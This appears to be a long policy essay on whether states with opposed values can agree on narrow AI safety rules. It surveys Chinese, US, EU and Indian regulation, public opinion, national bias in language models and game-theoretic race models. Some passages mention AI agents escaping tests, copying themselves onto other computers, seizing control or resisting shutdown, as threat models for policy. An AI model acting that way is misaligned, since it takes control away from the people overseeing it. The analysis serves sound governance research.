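In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of settlement an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a theory of law. Similarly, one person may support protecting an endangered species because they think God made it, another because it may be useful, and a third because they value wildlife for its own sake. Sunstein contrasted this with agreement on an abstraction that leaves particular cases open, as when people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

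Most AI ethics codes are agreements on abstract principles. States could instead agree on a specific AI safety rule while having different reasons for supporting it. For example, the United States and China could agree to warn each other within 72 hours if an AI agent escaped from a test. An American official might support the rule because the public deserves protection from careless companies, and a Chinese official because the Party must know about threats to order. They could agree on the rule without discussing liberty. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a similar arrangement in 2021 for people who disagreed over whether AI policy should focus on present harms or long-term dangers.

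Defenders of common values reply that each side's reasons for a rule matter when a case arises that its drafters did not foresee. The rule might not settle whether an agent that copied itself onto other computers inside its own company had escaped, or whether the government that received the warning could publish it. The American official's reasons favour publication, while the Chinese official's favour secrecy. They argue that AI changes so quickly that such cases would come up constantly, and each side would stretch the rule to suit its own purposes.

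Rawls thought that agreement on principles was "worthless" unless people also agreed on how to assess the evidence for applying them. He wanted them to rely on common sense and undisputed science. This helps those who think agreements can last without common values, since American and Chinese engineers don't need to share a political philosophy to agree on how to test whether a model resists shutdown. A joint technical body could settle many unforeseen cases, but it would have more trouble with publication, which is a political question.

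States that make an agreement for practical reasons might also come to support it on principle. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described how people who accept common rules reluctantly can come to value them after seeing them work. Religious toleration in Europe began as a truce between exhausted enemies, and many of their descendants now believe in it. His theory therefore gives states a reason to begin with a truce, even though he did not think a truce was enough. But the change in Europe took generations, and states may not have that long before AI gives one of them a decisive lead.

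### Whose values become universal?

Another objection is that principles described as universal usually come from whoever had the power to write them. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how the planned declaration of human rights could avoid being a statement of Western values. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, makes a related argument, tracing continuities between colonial power and how people now develop and govern AI.

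Governments of poorer countries have good grounds for complaint. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven international initiatives outside the UN. Only the seven rich democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. Even at UNESCO, only 102 of the 193 member states sent representatives to the expert meetings that revised the draft Recommendation, according to the *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The members acknowledged in the Recommendation that low- and middle-income countries had been underrepresented in the debate.

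A safety standard that does not mention values can still favour those who write it. If a standard required months of testing by specialist laboratories, a large American company could pay for it, but a small Kenyan one might not be able to. The Kenyan government could reasonably suspect that the rule protected the American company's market as well as the public. It would also have had no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable, or whether the added safety justified delaying better medical advice for rural clinics.

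One reply is that a rule can be right whoever wrote it. A dangerous AI system would threaten people in Nairobi whether or not a Kenyan had helped draft the shutdown procedure. The history of human rights is also less one-sided than critics suggest. P. C. Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India all helped shape the Universal Declaration of 1948, and Mehta got "all men" changed to "all human beings". Still, most of Africa was under colonial rule at the time and had no vote.

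However, a rule can be right and still not last. A government that accepts a standard because it needs foreign chips or loans has entered what Rawls calls a modus vivendi, and by his test it can be expected to drop the standard when it no longer needs them. People who want agreements to rest on common values therefore have as much reason as their critics to give poorer countries a real part in writing the rules. Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026) reports that UNESCO's director-general, Khaled el-Enany, has offered the agency as a "true moderator" in the debate over AI's risks.

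Bringing in more countries takes time, and it gives more governments a chance to weaken the text. This is less of a problem for narrow rules than for complete codes of ethics, because narrow rules require countries to accept fewer of each other's values. Kenya could accept a ban on AI systems that resist shutdown, for example, without adopting an American view of free speech or a Chinese view of social order, though it would still want a say in who inspects the systems.

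## How far states agree on values and on what makes AI safe

Governments may already have enough in common for narrow rules of this kind. Many have laws, orders and technical standards that describe what they consider unsafe AI. China, the United States, the European Union and India all treat cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers, and all worry about weapons. They disagree mostly about speech, surveillance and discrimination, and these disagreements do not always set China against the democracies.

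### China's content rules and safety framework

China's binding rules for generative AI are mostly about content. The 2023 measures forbid incitement against the socialist system, output that undermines national unity or social stability, pornography, ethnic hatred and harmful falsehoods. Companies must register a service before offering it to the public. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), counts 611 registered services by November 2025.

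A national standard that took effect that month, GB/T 45654, turns the rules into tests. It lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of "core socialist values". A provider must have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The provider must also have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company cannot satisfy the regulator with a model that avoids politics altogether.

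The AI Safety Governance Framework is broader, but it is guidance, not law. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a new version every September since 2024. In *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the committee already warned that AI might one day copy itself, gather resources and try to seize control from people. The second version sorted risks into five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found warnings in it about knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and about AI's potential to change traditional views of employment, fertility and education. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily (2025), described its aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

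TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists preventing loss of control as one of its five principles and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The committee warns that automated cyberattacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that failures online could cause physical harm. The framework also makes promoting innovation the top priority.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also enforces the content rules, so one agency oversees precautions against both rogue AI agents and political dissent. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who talks about AI safety may mean either or both.

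Other Chinese rules are closer to Western ones. TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 stress human leadership over AI systems (Jiang and Shi, 2026, *China promotes human-centered AI governance*). China's Supreme People's Court holds providers of generative software liable only if they were at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

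### American orders, European law and Indian guidelines

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on the subject. Three days later he signed another that made American dominance in AI the goal and called for systems free of ideological bias. In July he told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI. In December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force models to give false answers.

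The Trump administration still took some catastrophic risks seriously. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan also told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, so Washington, like Beijing, treated both weapons and political content as AI concerns.

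In September 2026 another order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but didn't change its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has since asked for comments on how to measure "SI-driven uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. It has also published advice on handling incidents during model training and testing.

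California has gone further than the federal government. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their plans for managing the risk of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident might involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

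The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for cases such as kidnappings and terrorist threats. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, developers assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

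India has so far preferred guidelines to a new AI law. In its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, the government listed loss of control among the main risks, along with malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. Other things being equal, it prioritises responsible innovation over cautious restraint. It has been stricter about content. Since February 2026, it has required platforms to label realistic AI-generated media and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

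| Status | Danger or use | China | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Biological and similar weapons | Warnings in the Framework | Government tests of models | Risk assessment by developers | Part of national security |
| Shared | Cyberattack | Warnings in the Framework | Government tests of models | Risk assessment by developers | Concern about critical infrastructure |
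| Shared | Loss of control | Principle of the Framework | Federal research; California's law | Risk assessment by developers | On the official list of risks |
| Contested | Political speech | Bans on content that threatens the state | Broad protection; neutrality test for federal purchases | Protection, with limits on hate speech | Protection, with blocking for public order |
| Contested | Live facial recognition by police | Routine use | No general federal ban | Ban with exceptions | No specific ban |
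| Contested | Discrimination by AI | Duty to prevent it | Federal hostility to some rules against it | Bias checks for high-risk systems | On the official list of risks |

States agree less about catastrophic dangers than the table suggests. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while China and India deal with loss of control mainly through guidance. The EU also exempts military and national security systems, and China's 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company keeps for its own use, so a dangerous system in a European army or a Chinese laboratory could fall outside these rules.

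Allies as well as rivals disagree on the contested items. China's rules on discrimination are closer to the EU's than to those of the United States. In December 2025 the US State Department accused Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the EU's law on online platforms, of promoting censorship and barred him from entering the country.

### Are national values drifting apart?

Laws change with governments, so they may be a poor guide to deeper values. The World Values Survey offers a longer record. Its interviewers asked the same 40 questions about values in every round between 1981 and 2022, and about 406,000 people in 76 countries took part in repeated surveys. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

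Countries diverged most on tolerance and obedience. The spread between them grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of people in Australia and 32 per cent in Pakistan named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest surveys, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

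Growing wealth has not closed the gap in values between countries. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, but faster in Canada, so the difference between them grew by half. The values of rich Western countries have diverged from those of the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have become more alike.

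These results count against the hope that trade and prosperity will soon give the United States and China the same values. But most of the divergence took place in the earlier rounds, and it has slowed since. The questions also cover topics such as divorce, religion and raising children, and do not measure how much risk of disaster people would accept.

Societies' values can also change in the same direction without converging. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 everyday norms and 25,422 people in 90 societies. It reports that people have generally become more relaxed about how others behave, although large differences between societies remain.

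In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues, website visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare if its brakes failed. They generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, including China and Japan. People in more individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives saved.

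The visitors chose to take part, and many were well-educated young men, so they were not representative of their countries. Still, they differed mostly in how strongly they held preferences that were common around the world. A rule against catastrophe mostly requires a shared wish to save more lives, so it needs much less agreement than a rule for choosing between a child and a pensioner.

### What the public thinks of AI

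Opinions of AI itself vary widely. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, an average of 51 per cent of people said products and services that use AI excited them and 50 per cent said they made them nervous. Many felt both. In Britain only 29 per cent were excited and 62 per cent were nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which groups Britain with the United States and other anxious English-speaking countries.

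Chinese respondents are far more positive about AI than Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists China with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the most optimistic countries. In Ipsos' 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole.

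For the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll, Gallup asked roughly 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China, 59 per cent expected help and 9 per cent expected harm. In North America, 47 per cent expected harm. The poll took place before ChatGPT's release, and answers to a general question about harm are weak evidence of what people think about losing control of a superintelligence. Pollsters have seldom asked Americans and Chinese the same questions about catastrophe.

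People also disagree about whom to trust. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reports that in the median country 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The survey was not conducted in China. If these figures are a guide, many people in much of the world would be suspicious of a safety rule written by the United States or China alone, even if they shared the concern behind it.

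### What surveys can show about governments

The public's values limit what a government can easily do, but they rarely determine its policy on a technical subject, as the American reversal on AI safety in early 2025 showed. Most voters care more about other issues, so officials and companies have a good deal of freedom.

Governments sometimes deliberately overrule common moral preferences. A year before Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine results, a German ethics commission put equal treatment first and decided that a self-driving car must not choose between people by age or sex. Most people who visited the Moral Machine would have spared the young.

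Surveys are even harder to interpret in China, where people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes and foreign pollsters need permission to work. China's leaders watch public opinion but do not have to win elections, so they could keep safety rules that the public dislikes or drop rules that it likes.

Surveys are more useful for judging how hard a policy would be to sustain. Public worry about AI could help an American president who wanted to slow its development. China's leaders would find it harder to use public fear, because people there expect so much from AI. But the leaders might need public support less, and their decisions would probably depend more on their own view of the danger and on what the United States was doing.

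### Whose values AI models carry

National values could also enter AI systems directly. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how favourable the writer seemed on a five-point scale, rather than asking for the model's own opinion.

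Compared with Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed widely. Google's model favoured figures with progressive views more than xAI's did, and Baidu's was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's, which seems to be intended for foreign customers as well.

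Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied where such leanings come from. Developers first train a model to predict text, mostly from the internet. They then train it to follow instructions and behave as they want, a stage called post-training. Bladon and Bent compared seven small models before and after post-training. They described incidents to the models, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, swapped the countries' names, and asked which side had acted more justifiably.

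Before post-training, nearly all the models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved towards their makers' side. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. None of the other three Chinese models clearly favoured China after post-training, and one had moved slightly against it. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as six to one about one time in eight, so the overall pattern only suggests that post-training moves models towards their makers' side. The models were also far smaller than the best current ones. But the change in Qwen is strong evidence that post-training can create a national bias.

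A model's answers can vary with the language of the question as well as with the model's origin. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither company is likely to have intended this, and the models probably absorbed it from Chinese state media in their training data. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, found that models generally preferred democratic leaders but rated authoritarian ones more favourably in Mandarin.

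The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models for political slant. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Three months later it found that the answers of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, matched about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. Foreigners who use the model in their own languages would therefore see much less of its political slant.

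CAISI is an interested party, since it was instructed to look for Chinese propaganda and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But academic research supports the general finding. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions and the Western ones 0 to 3 per cent. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just more cautious about everything.

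In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request, for example for help with organising a political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy or an imaginary place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the people wanted to demonstrate peacefully in support of the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media also cared more about collective action than about criticism.

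Developers use much the same methods to make a model refuse political requests as to make it refuse to help with a weapon. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety unless one knows what the model refuses. Liu and colleagues also found that the strictest models were not the hardest to trick.

### Do Chinese models take the shared dangers as seriously?

Chinese developers have had to train their models carefully on politics, but their precautions against some shared dangers look weaker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, published by CAISI,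 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Different values are one possible reason for Chinese developers to spend less on safety. China's pre-launch tests are mostly about content, so a company risks more trouble with its regulator over a forbidden political answer than over a detailed biological one. But Chinese developers also have less computing power and less money, and they are trying to catch up. Any of these could have the same effect.

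More recent behaviour suggests that the gap could narrow. In August 2026 the developer Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. The delay was short, and users can still remove safeguards once they have the weights. But the company recognised the danger without having to accept Western political values.

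CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had no section on political narratives, although its evaluation of DeepSeek the year before had emphasized them. The assessment covered the model's abilities and its safeguards on hacking and biology. American and Chinese testers could compare results on these subjects without agreeing about Taiwan or Tiananmen.

### Which disagreements could lead to catastrophe

Most disputes over political content have little direct connection to catastrophic risk. Refusing to discuss the Tiananmen killings does not make a Chinese chatbot more likely to escape its developer's control or help someone make a virus. American and European disagreements over hate speech and discrimination also have little direct connection to such risks. These disputes matter a great deal to the people they affect, but states could leave them unresolved without making a catastrophe more likely.

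Surveillance is a different case because it could lock in a government's values. Facial recognition does not make AI harder to control, but combined with models that refuse to help citizens organise, it could make a government much harder to remove. Many liberals consider that a catastrophe, while China's leaders are more likely to see a strong state as protection against disorder. If the liberals are right, the conflict over surveillance is about catastrophic risk, and safety tests will not settle it.

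National bias in models could also be dangerous if governments relied on those models in a military crisis. A system that usually rated its own country's actions as justified might encourage leaders to retaliate. Bladon and Bent's tests of small models do not show that military systems have this bias, but both sides would have reason to check for it.

Disagreement about acceptable risk affects the chance of catastrophe most directly, because a state's tolerance for risk affects how much testing it requires and how long it will wait. On this question, the United States and China are closer to each other than either is to the EU. Trump made AI dominance the goal, and China's standards committee TC260 put innovation first. India also prefers innovation to restraint. Agreement among these governments is part of the problem, because states that all want faster progress may all accept too much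 danger.

Decisions about open-weight models could also have terrible consequences, but the dispute over them is mostly about facts and interests. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers defend open weights partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence. The Trump administration also encouraged open models in its 2025 Action Plan. Better evidence about how much such models help attackers and defenders could change minds in both countries.

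Censorship can be dangerous when it delays bad news. In early 2003, Chinese officials concealed how far the SARS virus had spread in Beijing until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent, officials who saw the news as a threat to social stability might again hold back a warning that other countries needed. American companies can be slow too, as OpenAI was over the Medicare breach.

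## Whether value conflict makes states cut precautions: the formal models

A government that fears its rival's values has a reason to develop AI faster and test it less. How much it would cut precautions depends on how far ahead it is, what it knows about its rival and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. No past arms race is similar enough to settle the question, so economists and philosophers have modeled the AI race as a game in which each competitor chooses its precautions, expecting the others to act in their own interest. Modelers have to state their assumptions exactly, which makes it easier to see where they disagree, but they also choose most of the numbers, so their models can't be used to estimate the real odds of a catastrophe.

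### How enmity weakens precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

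The winning team's AI works safely with probability *s*, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for the team, from 0 to 1.

Now take two competitors who know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. The follower would then have less than an *s* − Δ chance of success, so overtaking is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

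(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2, it works out like this:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's victory, so it would abandon every precaution for any chance of winning. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where even a follower with no precautions cannot pass it. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower gets a payoff of 0.2 if the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and would get slightly less by overtaking. At an enmity of 0.2, the follower gets a payoff of 0.8 if a completely safe leader wins. It would have to cut its own safety below 0.8 to overtake, so it has no reason to try.

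This calculation includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's. A leader that felt no enmity toward its rival would still have to cut its precautions if the rival feared the leader's victory, so the leader has a selfish reason to reassure the rival.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. A developer could be in the second position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. The table uses their formulas to give the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

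| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, more enmity and more competitors both raise the risk. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises it too, because teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

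*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion about openness between rivals than these results suggest. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and cut their precautions sharply. On balance, the paper found it safer for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues assumed an extremely decisive race, in which the highest score always wins, so their warning about openness applies best if a tiny lead in AI would be enough to win.

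### What enmity leaves out

Enmity combines dislike of a rival's values with the loss of power that comes with defeat. A government might put its enmity at 0.5 because it abhors how its rival treats dissidents, or because it would lose markets and influence to a country much like itself. The model gives the same safety level in both cases, but they would need different remedies.

Sharing the winnings could reduce the fear of losing power. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this to the model by having companies promise in advance that the winner will give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner must give away half, and each company considers those donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls in effect to 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32 without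 anyone's values changing. States could perhaps share wealth or computing power in a similar way, but it is harder to see how they could divide the authority to decide what people may say.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as Bova and colleagues point out. Governments may disagree about how bad it would be, which matters because enmity measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 30 units if its rival won and 100 in a disaster. Its enmity is 0.3, and a rival with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of about 0.67. If the government comes to believe that it would lose only 60 units in a disaster, its enmity rises to 0.5 and the rival's safety level falls to 0.4, even though the government hates its rival no more than before. Better evidence about the danger could therefore lower enmity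 between states whose values stay the same.

Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Anyone who literally believes "Better dead than Red" has this preference.

### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

In the Armstrong model, a longer lead always allows the leader more safety, which supports the strategy of keeping democracies ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the effect of a longer lead depends on who is behind. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge at uncertain rates, so the one behind may catch up. Each state repeatedly chooses whether to use a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that uses the technology can choose a powerful version or a weaker but safer one.

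If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the state behind is close, it may gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands. The danger then falls if it draws level, because it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, and those running level are unlikely to cheat if they might well be caught, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

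This is a serious problem for the strategy of maintaining a democratic lead if Beijing is both very hostile and only months behind. A lead that short might provoke Beijing to gamble, though a lead of several years might discourage it.

Better safety techniques can also backfire in this model, because a state may respond to a safer technology by using a more powerful version of it. This happens less when enmity is high, since very hostile states may already be using the riskiest version. Enmity itself either increases the risk of disaster in this model or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues expect that Britain would be unlikely to take risks to match a new American weapon, but that Russia might. Britain is also an American ally, however, so the example does not show how much of the difference comes from values.

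### Racing without a clash of values

Competitors can race hard even when their values do not conflict. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that want the same commercial prize and would all suffer from the same catastrophe. In its main example, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

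Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of that gap in risk, or 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario and calculated how strong the contest would have to be to explain them. These figures therefore do not prove why real companies race, but they show that commercial rivalry alone could produce a great deal of danger. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its competitors only partly slow down. The White House accord of September 2026 requires audits but does not limit speed, so it would not slow this race.

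Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two such companies would slow down on their own. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. Each company's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. The companies are "pacing" if they advance no faster than safety knowledge.

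Suppose that safety knowledge advances half as fast as the companies could, that a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The outcome then depends on the rate at which disaster would arrive once the companies go too far. If the rate is below 0.5, they race, because the risk is too small to give up profits for. If it is above 1, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not, because a company would rather slow down even if its rival never did. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, because each company does what it expects its rival to do.

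The closest thing to enmity in this model is the harm a company suffers from its rival's progress, and it has almost the opposite effect. If that harm rises from 1 to 1.5, and the rate of disaster is constant once the companies go too far, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The more each company suffers from the other's progress, the more both gain by stopping together. In the Armstrong model, a team that cuts its precautions can win outright, whereas in this model nobody wins for good and a company that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same.

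Restraint therefore requires each company to see what the other is doing. If companies can keep new models secret for a while, one can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the secrecy is brief enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track models before release. They wrote about companies that care only about profit, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

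*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. In this model, even two companies that feel that way will race until disaster strikes if each has too little trust in the other's rationality. A value conflict between states could do great damage by reducing that trust, even if it didn't make either state want to race. If the American or Chinese government thought the other's leaders were fanatics, it might race against a rival that would gladly have stopped.

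### How cooperation can survive opposed values

Most rivals deal with each other year after year, so they can punish cheating. Suppose two states choose every year whether to take full precautions. If both do, each gets 3 units. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. If neither does, each gets 1. In a single year, a state gets more by not taking full precautions, whatever the other state does.

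Over many years, each state can take precautions until the other cheats, and then never again. If each year's benefits are worth 90 per cent of the previous year's, as in the earlier example of a declining power, lasting cooperation is worth 30 units. A state that cheats gets 4 units now and 1 a year afterwards, worth 13 in all, so both states keep to the agreement.

Now suppose their values are so opposed that each counts half of the other's gain as its own loss. Cooperation brings each of them only 1.5 units a year, worth 15 in total. Cheating brings 4 now and 0.5 a year afterwards, worth 8.5. Cooperation still wins, although it is worth half as much as before. If each state counts a share *v* of the other's gain as a loss, and next year's benefits are worth *δ* times this year's, cooperation lasts as long as

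*δ* ≥ (1 + 3*v*)/(3 + *v*).

With *δ* at 0.9, the states can cooperate until *v* reaches about 0.8. Cooperation becomes impossible however patient they are only when *v* is 1, meaning every gain for one state is an equal loss for the other. To cooperate, each state only has to prefer a future of continued cooperation to the one that would follow cheating, even if it disapproves of the other state.

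A decisive prize changes this, because a state that wins it no longer has to fear punishment. The commitment problem involves the same difficulty, since nobody can hold the stronger state to its promise. Suppose that a year of cheating also brings some chance of a permanent lead in AI, which would let the winner take 4 units a year for ever, starting the following year. Those gains are worth 36 units today. If the states have no value conflict, cheating pays once the chance of winning the prize is above 63 per cent. If each counts half of the other's gain as a loss, cheating pays once the chance is above 21 per cent. The prize is the same size in both cases, but states with opposed values lose less when cooperation ends.

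This example leaves out the risk of disaster, which would make cheating less attractive. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes that risk in a simulation of AI developers who tend to imitate whoever does best. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some copy their opponent's last move. Every step of the race brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a huge prize. In one version, careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones.

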